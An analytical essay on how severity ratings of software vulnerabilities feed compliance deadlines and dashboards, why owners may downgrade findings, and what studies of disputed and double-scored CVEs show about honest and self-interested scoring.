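# Incentives to downgrade safety findings when severity ratings decide compliance status

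## How a severity rating becomes a compliance status

Organisations that look for safety and security problems usually record each one as a finding and give it a severity rating, typically low, medium, high or critical. The rating helps people decide what to fix first. Many organisations also have rules that use it to determine whether a deadline applies, whether a dashboard shows green, whether a product may ship or whether the organisation must tell a regulator. The result under such a rule (pass or fail, on time or overdue) is the compliance status, and the point on the severity scale where a duty or penalty begins is the threshold.

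When a compliance status depends on a severity rating, some people have a reason to care about the rating itself. An engineering manager with a high finding must find time for the repair or explain the delay. A medium rating may spare the manager from doing either this quarter. If the manager can also set or change the rating, the easiest way to get a good status may be a downgrade, meaning any change to a less serious rating, whether justified or not. Accountants, pollution auditors, bond raters and police forces have all worked under versions of this arrangement, and some AI developers now rate the dangers of their own models under rules that attach duties to the rating. There is little direct evidence from inside AI developers, so much of what can be said about them is inferred from the other fields.

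The link between severity ratings and compliance status is easiest to see in software security, where the rules are public and vendors document what their products do when a user edits a rating.

### From scanner to dashboard

A retailer with a few hundred servers might run a weekly scan that compares the software on each machine with lists of known flaws. Most of these flaws have a public identifier, called a CVE, and a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Datadog's *Severity Modifier Rules* lists the severity bands in version 3 of the system as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). The score that normally comes with a CVE is the base score, which describes "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", according to CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a manual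 from the working group behind CVSS. The base score therefore contains no information about the retailer's own network.

The company then sets a number of days for each band. DefectDojo's *Assign Priority, Risk and SLAs (Pro)*, the manual for a product that tracks findings, describes how an administrator enters the days allowed for each level in a service level agreement (SLA). The countdown starts when the finding first appears. A finding repaired within the deadline gets a green check mark, while one still open after it gets a red X and a negative number showing how many days it is overdue. Dashboards for executives count the findings within and outside their SLA.

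Suppose the retailer allows 30 days for high findings and 90 for medium ones (these figures are illustrative; companies set their own). A flaw that scores 6.9 then has 60 more days than one that scores 7.0, while flaws that score 7.0 and 8.9 have the same deadline. A small change in a score therefore affects the deadline only if it moves the flaw into a different band. Each step also discards information, as the description of a flaw is reduced to a number, a band, a date, a check mark and finally a percentage. A director who reads that 87.5% of high findings are on time cannot tell from that figure which systems are exposed or who graded the findings.

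### Thresholds from outside the company

Outside bodies set some of the severity thresholds that decide compliance. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, the data security standard of the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC). It requires a passing scan of internet-facing systems at least once every three months, run by an Approved Scanning Vendor, a firm that the council has qualified. According to PCI SSC's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, a passing external scan generally contains no vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher and none of the faults that fail a scan automatically, such as default passwords. PCI SSC's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) states the same rule in grades, allowing nothing rated "medium" or "high" in the vendor's report. The merchant's bank or the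 card brand may ask to see the evidence.

Under guidance from PCI SSC (2012), a flaw that could only knock a system offline does not fail the scan, whatever its score, because an outage does not expose card data. Otherwise, a single finding at 4.0 fails the merchant, while any number of findings at 3.9 do not. The merchant also has little say over the score. According to Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, the manual for one scanning product, scores from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue, take priority, and the scanning vendor's own calculation comes last.

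Inside the company's own network the same standard works quite differently. PCI SSC's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities* states that a company need not accept outside rankings. It may weigh them against its own environment and assign the rank it thinks right. That rank then fixes what the company owes:

- The company must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release.
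- It must also resolve high-risk vulnerabilities, but it sets the patching time frame itself. Holloway and Bloomfield, in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a slide deck for the council, give 60 days as an example.
- It must "address" everything lower, which can include accepting a low-risk flaw after a documented risk analysis.

Moving an internal finding from critical to high therefore swaps a fixed month for a period of the company's choosing, and moving it from high to medium can turn a duty to repair into a duty to think about it. The organisation that pays for the repair does the grading. (Who within it may approve the change is a question of separation of duties.)

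US federal agencies also had deadlines based on severity, but *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), replaces the severity band with four yes-or-no questions: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether success gives the attacker total rather than partial control. CISA issued the directive on June 10, 2026, and it revokes two earlier ones, ExecutiveGov reported. Agencies must begin to apply the resulting deadlines by December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

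CISA publishes the answers on exploitation, automation and control for every CVE, but each agency answers the question about exposure itself. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all sixteen combinations of answers. Comparing pairs that differ only in exposure shows how that answer affects the response timeline.

| Already exploited | Automatable | Attacker's control | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
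|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic check | 3 days, with forensic check |

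In six of the eight pairs, a "no" on exposure gives a longer deadline. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that taking a machine off the public internet can move 76.7% of its vulnerabilities to longer deadlines. Tenable sells tools for this purpose, but the direction of the effect follows from the table. The directive rightly rewards taking a machine off the internet, since this lowers the risk. However, incorrectly tagging an exposed machine as not exposed in the inventory gives the same extra time without lowering the risk.

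Still, exposure is a better basis for a deadline than a judgement of severity, because an outsider can test whether a machine answers from the internet. Agencies must maintain access for CISA's scanners and attest to their exposed addresses every quarter (CISA, 2026). Some of the newer rules also require evidence for the less urgent answer. FedRAMP's rules require cloud providers to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. DefectDojo applies a similar default when it calculates FedRAMP deadlines. If nobody has established a fact, the product uses whichever value the policy treats as more urgent.

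### What an edited rating changes

Vendors expect customers to change ratings and build in tools for doing so. Tenable's *Recast* describes three kinds of rule. A recast rule changes a finding's visible severity, for example from critical to low, and dashboards and standard reports then count it under the new label. An accept rule removes the finding from active totals and default reports. A change-result rule turns a failed configuration check directly into a passed one, which, according to the manual, "Improves compliance percentages for the asset." The raw scan results don't change and the product keeps a history of the rules, so an auditor can reconstruct what happened, but ordinary reports show the new label.

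Datadog's product runs its severity rules before the rules that mute findings, set due dates and open repair tickets, so those later steps all use the changed severity. One rule can cover every finding that shares a tag. The product also sets the adjusted score to roughly the midpoint of the new severity band, so a 9.8 moved to medium becomes about 5.5. The original score remains visible in the finding's side panel.

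In ServiceNow's system, the owner of a repair asks for a lower risk rating and a vulnerability manager or analyst approves it, usually because another safeguard, called a "compensating control", makes the flaw harder to exploit. ServiceNow's *Impact of the compensating controls on risk score and expiration date* gives an example in which a critical score of 90 out of 100 drops to 69, the top of the medium band. A separate field preserves the original score, and the reduction expires on a set date. But a repair task can gain new findings after the approval. These inherit the lower rating, and the product calculates their deadlines from "the reduced risk level, not the original scanner-severity level".

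If the retailer has 40 open high findings and 12 are overdue, the other 28, or 70%, are on time. If somebody then moves eight of the overdue findings to medium, the dashboard shows 32 high findings with 4 overdue. The same 28 findings are on time, but they now make up 87.5% of the total, even though nobody has fixed anything. If the eight findings are between 31 and 90 days old, they are not overdue as medium findings either, because the deadline is still counted from the day of detection but is now 90 days.

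If the team had repaired those eight findings instead of downgrading them, the count of open findings would be the same, with 32 high, 4 overdue and 87.5% on time. But the honest route does worse on another common measure, the share of findings repaired within SLA. DefectDojo permanently marks a finding repaired after its deadline with a red X in the column for that measure. Eight late repairs would keep the share of the original 40 findings that met their deadline no higher than 70%, while eight downgrades would remove the late findings from the high total before anyone repaired them.

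### When a downgrade pays

The owner of a finding can fix it, miss the deadline and take the consequences, or lower the rating. A downgrade pays, in the narrow sense of costing the owner less, when

cheaper of (cost of fixing, cost of missing the deadline) > effort of the change + chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a repair takes three engineer-days, or $3,000 of the team's budget, and missing the deadline costs the team the equivalent of $5,000 in escalations and lost goodwill. The repair is the cheaper of the two honest options. The owner could instead downgrade the finding, which takes $100 of staff time to justify in writing. If reviewers catch 5% of unjustified downgrades and the penalty is equivalent to $10,000 for the owner, the expected penalty is $500. The downgrade therefore costs $600 in total and saves the owner $2,400 compared with the repair. To remove that saving, the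 chance of detection would have to rise to 29%, or the penalty to $58,000. If the repair cost only $400, it would be cheaper than the downgrade.

These figures are invented, but the model shows that the pressure to downgrade should be greatest where repairs are expensive, ratings are quick to edit and checks are weak. The owner's calculation also leaves out most of the damage if an attacker uses the flaw, because that damage falls mainly on customers and the rest of the company, and very little of it on the team that lowered the rating. Bad ratings are hardest to detect where severity is debatable, since a reviewer who suspects one has to show that no reasonable person would have chosen it. Specialists often disagree about CVSS scores, which leaves a lot of room to defend a lowered rating.

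The expected penalty rises if one discovery leads to others. With eight downgrades and a 5% chance of catching each, the chance that reviewers catch at least one is about 34%. If catching one prompts them to check the owner's other edits, and each unjustified downgrade carries a $10,000 penalty, the expected penalty for all eight is about $27,000. The repairs would have cost $24,000, so downgrading no longer saves the owner money, even though reviewers initially check no more cases than before.

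Few people probably make the cool comparison of downsides that the model assumes. A manager under pressure can sincerely come to believe that a flaw is less serious than it looked, which takes less effort than lying and brings less fear of detection. The dashboard looks the same whether the manager believes the lower rating or is lying about it.

### Honest downgrades and one-sided appeals

Many downgrades are correct. A base score reflects the worst case, and a scanner often cannot detect that a machine is on an isolated network with no customer data. The CVSS working group strongly recommends that users supplement the base score with information about current threats and their own environment. Holloway and Bloomfield illustrate the role of context with a worn tyre, then add that it is a damaged spare, and then that it is lying in a garage. SC Media quoted a practitioner as saying there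 "will always be" a frequent need to reclassify findings, particularly those from automated tools. Datadog's manual suggests downgrades for isolated environments and upgrades for databases that hold personal information.

A sensible system therefore allows appeals. In the payment card scheme, merchants can contest a failed scan. Tenable's *Disputes* names three common grounds: the scanner reported a flaw that is not there, perhaps because it read a version number and missed a patch the supplier had applied to the old version; another safeguard, such as a firewall, blocks the attack; or the score is wrong for this configuration. A security engineer at the scanning vendor accepts or rejects the dispute. The vendor may lower a vulnerability's ranking if it can confirm that the risk is lower, but PCI SSC (2017) tells vendors to base this on the customer's actual systems, not on "general trends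 or assumptions".

Appeals can bias the ratings as a whole even if every appeal is honest and every decision is correct. Suppose that out of 100 findings, 15 are rated too high and 15 too low. The owners appeal the ratings that are too high and win every time. They do not appeal the ones that are too low, because winning would bring them more work and a tighter deadline. The appeals raise the number of correct ratings from 70 to 85, but the 15 remaining errors are all ratings that are too low.

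Suppose all 30 errors are between medium and high, and 40 of the 100 findings are initially rated high. Fifteen of those 40 should be medium, and another 15 rated medium should be high. These errors happen to cancel out, so the dashboard shows the correct total of 40 high findings. Once appeals lower the 15 overrated findings to medium, the dashboard shows 25, although the true number is still 40.

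Nobody in this example has behaved badly, so the bias is hard to find by reviewing appeals. A reviewer who reopened all 15 would agree with every one. The review would miss the upgrades that nobody requested, because disputes begin with a failed scan and a merchant with an undeserved pass has no reason to ask for an upgrade. Many downgrades with few upgrades are therefore weak evidence of misconduct. The pattern could come from bad faith, one-sided appeals, or a scanner that overstates most risks, and only grading uncontested findings afresh can distinguish between these explanations.

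### Three ways to improve a status without a repair

A company can also get a better result without editing the rating, either by changing what that rating requires or by moving the threshold that turns a score into a grade.

The payment card standard, PCI DSS, is an example of changing the requirement. PCI SSC's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* explains that version 4.0.1 went back to older wording, under which the 30-day patch rule "applies only for 'critical vulnerabilities.'" A company with a high-severity vulnerability could therefore lose its fixed deadline even though the flaw and its rating had not changed. The council made this change publicly, after taking comments on a draft. Inside a company, one administrator can make a similar change in a few minutes. DefectDojo lets authorised users change the number of days for each severity level, or untick a box so that a level has no enforced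 deadline.

Some products let users move the threshold just as easily. Qualys' *Customize PCI Risk Ranking* describes a report template in which users can redefine the CVSS ranges that count as high, medium and low. The pass mark for an official external scan is still the council's 4.0, but a company can set different ranges in its own reports. DefectDojo recommends cut-offs between its risk levels but lets customers replace them.

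Suppose the eight findings at the retailer are between 31 and 60 days old and score between 7.0 and 7.4, while all its other high findings score 7.5 or more.

| Change | High findings | Overdue | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 70% |
| Rating: move eight findings to medium | 32 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Requirement: allow 60 days for high findings instead of 30 | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| Threshold: start the high band at 7.5 instead of 7.0 | 32 | 4 | 87.5% |

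There can be good reasons for all three changes. A 30-day deadline may be unrealistic for equipment that needs a planned shutdown, and a severity band that includes half of all findings does not help set priorities. Editing ratings affects only the findings someone selects, and the products described above keep the original value next to the new one. Changing a deadline or cut-off affects every finding at that level, including future ones, but leaves the underlying scores unchanged, so a reviewer who samples edited ratings would miss it. To catch the change, the reviewer would need the dated history of the settings and last quarter's figures recalculated under the old rules.

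## Disputes over the severity of software vulnerabilities

A company that edits a severity rating in its own dashboard usually starts from the score published with the CVE, which the vendor of the faulty product often set. A low score makes the product look safer and gives customers more time to install the patch if their deadlines depend on it. People who look for flaws in other firms' products tend to have the opposite interest, since a high score can bring them a larger reward and more attention. The two groups have argued over individual scores for years, and researchers have now compared tens of thousands of scores.

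### Who scores a CVE

The CVE Program, which runs the system of public vulnerability identifiers, delegates most of the work to CVE numbering authorities (CNAs). Each CNA assigns identifiers and publishes records for a defined set of products or discoveries. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) report that there were 458 CNAs in mid-2025. Of the 288 whose scores they studied, 214 were vendors, which handle flaws in their own products. The others included research groups, open-source projects, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

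A vendor that is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) gets the first chance to decide whether a reported flaw in its product should get a CVE ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) call this a "right of first refusal". If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. Every CVE record must name an affected product, describe the flaw, give its type or cause and link to a public reference, but a severity score is optional.

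NIST, the US standards institute, then adds details in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Until April 2026, it aimed to score every CVE, even those the CNA had already scored. Many flaws therefore have two scores, one from an organisation that may have made the product and one from the NVD's analysts.

Both come from the same eight questions, called base metrics in version 3.1 of CVSS. Four cover where the attacker must be, whether the attack needs special conditions, which access rights it requires and whether a victim has to do something. A fifth, called scope, covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a number.

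A single answer can change a flaw's severity rating. A flaw scores 9.8, which is critical, if an attacker can exploit it over the internet with no special conditions, no account and no help from the victim, and if the attack fully compromises the vulnerable component. If the scorer decides that the victim must first click a link, the score drops to 8.8, which is high. For internal systems under the payment card standard, that change can remove the one-month patching deadline.

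### How a dispute proceeds

Anyone may dispute the content of a CVE record. The dispute policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted sets out a ladder of appeals:

1. The objector sends reasons and evidence to the CNA responsible for the record. The CNA must acknowledge them within three business days and should normally decide within five more.
2. If the CNA agrees, it corrects the record. If it refuses, or takes an extension of more than 15 business days, the objector can go to the Root above it.
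3. The next step is a Top-Level Root, such as MITRE, the non-profit organisation that also administers the programme.
4. The Council of Roots has the last word if it chooses to take the case. If it declines, the decision of the Top-Level Root stands.

When the programme upholds an objection but the CNA will not change the record, another authority adds a "disputed" tag and explains why. According to VulDB, a vulnerability database that is itself a CNA, a second version of the policy took effect on July 2, 2025. That version clarified the process, and the current rules still require the tag and an explanation.

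The organisation that wrote the record, which may be the vendor, is thus the first to judge a complaint. A supervisor can also be a vendor, as with the software company Red Hat, which is a Root and settles disputes involving the CNAs under it, subject to appeal to MITRE. Still, a vendor cannot block a record indefinitely, because MITRE can assign a CVE for another authority's product after a valid dispute over a refusal. In a case described in CVE Board minutes, one CNA challenged a vendor's handling of a report on a researcher's behalf and ended up publishing the record itself. Alec Summers of MITRE told CyberScoop that arrangements like these limit how often authorities can hide flaws.

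The dispute procedure works better for deciding whether a flaw exists than how severe it is. The 2022 policy's examples concern whether a flaw is real and whether a record has enough detail to reproduce it. A wrong score could count as an inaccuracy, but tagging a record as disputed doesn't give customers another score to use. Members of the CVE Board have debated what to do about records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to keep showing both views. Objections to the NVD's scores have to go to NIST instead, because NIST sets them.

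Few disputes appear in CVE records. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 with a 2025 label, or 0.3%. The CVE programme had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Beardsley suggests that the process may be so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it, or that most records may be basically fine. His count leaves out disputes that never reached the programme, including the best-known one over a Microsoft rating.

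### Researchers who wanted higher ratings

In August 2020 Oskars Vegeris, a security engineer at Evolution Gaming, told Microsoft that a malicious Teams message could run an attacker's code on the recipient's computer. The recipient only had to see the message, and the code could spread itself to other users. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important, Spoofing", which Vegeris complained was one of the lowest ratings in the bounty programme. Microsoft fixed the flaw within about two months but issued no CVE, saying that Teams updates automatically.

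Without a CVE there was no public CVSS score to dispute, but the formula shows how much the label could matter. Consider a flaw that someone with an ordinary account can exploit over the network, with no special conditions and no action by the victim. If the result is spoofing, and the scorer records a small loss of confidentiality and integrity, the score is 5.4, or medium. If the attacker can run any code, and the scorer records a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability but leaves the other metrics unchanged, the score is 8.8, or high.

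The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaw reports from researchers, made a similar complaint about CVE-2024-38112 in July 2024. Attackers were using shortcut files to open web pages in the retired Internet Explorer browser, which let them install malware. Microsoft again classified the flaw as spoofing, while the Zero Day Initiative said it allowed remote code execution. The programme also complained that Microsoft had released the fix without telling or crediting the people who reported the flaw.

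The "spoofing" label did not affect the flaw's severity score. Microsoft scored it 7.5 on the assumption that an attack would cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It rated the attack complexity as high because the attacker had to prepare the target's environment first. With low complexity, the score would have been 8.8, which is also in the high band. US federal agencies had to act in any case, because CISA had put the flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. But a customer who sorted patches by description might well have put "spoofing" below "remote code execution".

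In both disputes, Microsoft rated flaws in its own products, and its critics stood to gain from a higher rating. Bounty programmes commonly pay more for severe flaws, and a firm that buys and publishes research benefits when its discoveries look important. The critics' technical objections could still be right. Nobody without a stake in either dispute rated the flaws again, so the public record does not show whether Microsoft was protecting itself or applying its own definitions strictly.

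### Maintainers who wanted lower ratings

The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had the reverse problem. In August 2023 they learned that somebody had obtained the identifier CVE-2020-19909 for a bug they had fixed in 2019. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the bug 9.8 out of 10. It occurred when a user told curl to wait for an unreasonably long time before retrying a download. The number was too large for the program to store, so curl waited for the wrong length of time.

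Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected that the bug was not a security problem. The CVE Program kept the record but marked it as disputed, and the NVD cut its score from 9.8 to 3.3. Most of the drop comes from the impact metrics. Replacing a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability with a small loss of availability lowers the score to 5.3. Requiring local access to the machine lowers it to 4.0, and one further condition, such as an action by the user, lowers it to 3.3.

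CVE-2023-42282 concerned ip, a small package that JavaScript programs use to handle internet addresses. A function that checks whether an address is public wrongly identified a private address as public when it was written in an unusual format. An application that relied on this check for security might let an attacker reach an internal machine. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10. Fedor Indutny, the package's maintainer, disputed the severity and made the project's GitHub page read-only in June 2024. GitHub later reduced the rating in its own database to low.

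The impact metrics were again the weak point. A score of 9.8 requires a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the harm from a wrong answer about an address depends on the application that receives it. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst when key information is missing. This practice leads to high scores for small components whose records contain little information about how programs use them, even if the analysts have no bias for or against the maintainer.

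Maintainers also have an interest in lower scores. A critical rating triggers alerts in the scanners of everyone who uses the package, and many of those users write to the maintainer, who is often an unpaid volunteer. Reporters can gain from a CVE whether or not the flaw matters. In a discussion that Stenberg started under the name bagder, another developer remarked that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a surge of plausible but technically wrong reports produced with generative AI. The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many such reports.

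Stenberg started that discussion because a reporter had escalated a dispute with curl to MITRE. Curl had been a CNA for about two years, so its developers were the first to decide whether a flaw in their own software deserved a CVE, and they had decided that this one did not. Becoming a CNA protects a project against records like CVE-2020-19909, but it also gives the project the same conflict of interest that critics see in Microsoft.

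### 44,180 flaws scored twice

Disputes that reach the press are a poor guide to ordinary scoring because they include only cases where someone was angry enough to complain. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected all 72,122 CVEs up to January 2025 that had a CVSS 3.1 score from a CNA. The NVD had also scored 44,180 of these. For each CVE scored by both, the researchers counted how many of the eight metrics differed, giving a distance from 0 (no differences) to 8.

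The median distance was at least 1 at 194 (73%) of the 266 CNAs with double-scored flaws. When the researchers counted a missing NVD score as agreement, since many users take whatever score they find, the share was 48% of 288 CNAs. Of the 43,997 double-scored flaws in the regression, 26,931 (61%) conflicted.

Some authorities differed from the NVD far more than others, and on different metrics. VulDB had a median distance of 3 from the NVD and disagreed with it about confidentiality on 3,896 of 4,742 flaws. Wordfence, a website security company, disagreed about user interaction on 957 of 2,132 flaws, and Intel disagreed about attack complexity on 271 of 540. Oracle almost never differed from the NVD, with no more than two mismatches on any metric across 335 flaws.

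Zhang and colleagues then estimated how the type of authority affects the odds of a difference. They report that the odds are about 1.9 times as high for vendors as for other authorities, 9.8 times as high for researchers and 1.8 times as high for national response teams. They found lower odds for open-source projects (0.8 times) and hosted services (0.2 times). They also report that the odds are about eight times as high when the CNA publishes its score before the NVD does.

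In their model, the effect of each type can vary with who scored first, so these odds strictly apply only where the NVD went first. The other column of odds in the table below comes from adding the published coefficients. The last two columns do the same for the size of the gap, which the researchers estimated on the 26,931 conflicting flaws. A negative gap means the CNA's score was lower than the NVD's.

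| Type of authority | Odds of a difference, NVD first | Odds of a difference, CNA first | Gap in points, NVD first | Gap in points, CNA first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Researcher | 9.8 | 1.5 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Response team | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Open source | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Hosted service | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Bug bounty provider | 1.6 | 11.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

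The odds ratios compare each type with authorities that belong to none of the six, given the same order of scoring. A vendor that scores first is less likely to differ from the NVD than one of those authorities scoring first, with an odds ratio of 0.7. One possible reason is that NVD analysts often accept a vendor's published answers. If so, agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence that the vendor was right, because the NVD's answers were not independent.

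### Whether vendors score high or low

The direction of the gap between vendor and NVD scores is most relevant to incentives. Zhang and colleagues' regression table does not support their conclusion that vendors who disagree with the NVD tend to score higher, by about 1.2 points. That conclusion, if correct, would count against the suspicion that vendors play down their own flaws.

The 1.2 is the vendor coefficient, +1.187, which compares vendors with other authorities. Comparing vendors with the NVD requires adding the model's constant, −1.477. The sum is −0.29, so the model predicts that a vendor's score will be about 0.3 points below the NVD's when the two conflict. Each word in the flaw's description adds 0.002, so the gap is about −0.2 for a 30-word description and reaches zero at around 145 words.

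Vendors therefore score higher than most other authorities, but not clearly higher than the NVD. Some authorities belong to more than one type, and the coefficients for those types are added together. For a vendor that is also a hosted service and scores second, the predicted gap is about +0.2. The paper gives no margin of error for these sums, so −0.3 may not differ reliably from zero. The model also explains only about 12% of the variation in the gaps, so individual vendors and flaws can be far from the average.

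The table also fits an earlier result better than Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They criticise as "misleading" the conclusion by Coutinho and colleagues (2024) that the NVD generally scores higher than CNAs, because that study looked closely at only ten CNAs. But their own model predicts that every type of CNA, considered separately, scores lower than the NVD.

Vendors' scores could be lower than NVD's on average even if no vendor deliberately understated severity. If NVD analysts assume the worst when a description is vague, and the vendor knows that the attack needs an unusual setting, the vendor's score will be lower and more accurate. An average difference near zero would not rule out deliberate understatement either, since a few lowered scores could go unnoticed among many honest ones that differ in both directions. Vendors also have reasons to score high. They want customers to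 install patches, and a vendor that plays down a flaw looks bad if attackers exploit it soon afterward.

A better test would look for clustering just below the thresholds. If vendors lower scores to spare themselves or their customers a deadline, unusually many of their scores should fall just below 7.0 or 9.0, and the NVD's scores for the same flaws should not show the same excess. The comparison with the NVD is essential because the CVSS formula produces some numbers much more often than others, so scores cluster even when everyone is honest. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, though their data would allow it.

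The figures for people who report flaws are no easier to interpret. Authorities in the researcher category give scores well below the NVD's, the opposite of what exaggeration would produce. However, these organisations can publish CVEs and may behave differently from a freelance bounty hunter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bug bounty providers disagree with the NVD about impact because reporters emphasise damage to earn rewards. Their regression on the impact metrics covers just four providers and shows that the answers differ, but not which side chose the more severe one.

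### How much of the disagreement is honest

Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD and six CNAs to explain their differences, then discussed the answers with seven more experts from the group that maintains CVSS. They sorted the explanations into eight causes:

- Both scores can be right, for example because one distributor of a program turns on a protection that another leaves off.
- Flaws with the same description can differ in their type or in the product affected.
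- Some CNAs explain only their unusual answers, which leaves outsiders to guess at the rest.
- People make mistakes when they submit a record.
- The description lacks the detail needed to answer a question.
- The CNA has internal information, or a working attack, that the NVD has not seen.
- When a flaw allows several attacks, one organisation scores the worst of them and another combines them all.
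- The CVSS specification is ambiguous.

Missing detail and unequal information each applied to five of the twelve flaws that the researchers used as examples. One of the twelve, CVE-2019-5736, let an attacker break out of a software container and take over the machine running it. Red Hat rated the attack complexity as high, which gives a score of 7.7, while the NVD rated it as low, which gives 8.6. Two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed with the NVD about complexity but found that the attacker needed administrator rights inside the container. Both the NVD and Red Hat had recorded that no rights were needed. The analysts' ratings also give a score of 7.7. All three scores are in the high band, so a deadline based on the band would not have changed.

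Self-interest is not among the eight causes, but this is weak evidence that it plays no part. The researchers asked organisations about their own scores, and told them in the email invitation that "there is no right or wrong but just different reasons". Few security teams would admit in reply that they had lowered a score to avoid bad publicity.

Inconsistent scores from one organisation for near-identical flaws are better evidence of honest error. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with the same description, type of flaw and product. Microsoft scored the flaws inconsistently within 75 of these groups (47%). The NVD, which had no product to protect, did so in 62 (39%). Some of the flaws may have differed in ways the descriptions did not mention.

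In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw and found inconsistent answers on attack vector, user interaction and scope. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Each person had scored four flaws, so if the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one rating, and the changes were independent, about one rating in four changed.

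No deadline or bonus depended on these participants' answers. Features of the metrics explained wrong answers better than the participants' experience did. Assessments took about five minutes on average, and 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Although 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

Ratings also vary within a single project. Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, compared three severity ratings for ten years of flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser: the initial rating in the bug tracker, the rating in Mozilla's security advisory, and the rating in the NVD. The three resulting rankings agreed only weakly. The initial rating was often missing or too low, and the reporter's expertise was one of the factors linked to these errors.

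All three sources gave the same relative rank to only two of ten flaws fixed in Firefox 77. Mozilla's security team put seven in its top group, and the NVD put five in its own. Two of the flaws that Mozilla ranked highest were in the NVD's lowest group. The vendor rated its own flaws as more severe than the outsiders did, but ten flaws from one release are too few to establish a general tendency.

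If about a quarter of ratings change when the same person rates the same vulnerabilities again, one low score near the edge of a band is weak evidence of bias. Random error should move scores in both directions. If an organisation that benefits from low scores persistently rates vulnerabilities lower than someone with the same technical information and no stake in the result, the difference would be harder to attribute to random error.

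### The end of routine second scores

For some years the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) audited the severity scores assigned by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), through a program called the Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process. NVD analysts scored the same vulnerabilities from public information and compared their scores with the CNA's. If the scores matched often enough, the NVD could accept the CNA's scores and check only samples from then on.

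In the data of Zhang and colleagues, Oracle's answers agreed well with the NVD's, while Intel's answers on attack complexity agreed poorly. But agreement shows only that the NVD would have reached the same answers from the published information, and the vendor often writes the description that the NVD's analysts read. Some CNAs told the researchers that they publish notes explaining their choices, which help the NVD reach the same score. If a vendor leaves out a detail that would raise the severity, both scores may be too low.

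On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely give a separate score to a CVE that already had one from its CNA. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers already exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in critical software (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). Anyone can email NIST to ask for a separate score on a CVE.

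An independent second score therefore still exists for older flaws and is available on request, but most new flaws that a vendor has scored will not have one. The change also makes future agreement figures harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that only 16% of CNAs had a median distance of at least 1 between February 2025 and March 2026, compared with 48% before. They suggest that better descriptions may have helped. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%.

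However, both percentages come from the count that treats a missing NVD score as agreement. Suppose a CNA scores 100 flaws, the NVD scores 80 of them, and the two differ on 60. The median distance is at least 1. If the NVD scores only 40 the following year and differs on 30, the two still disagree on 75% of the flaws they both scored, but 70 of the 100 flaws now count as agreements and the median falls to 0.

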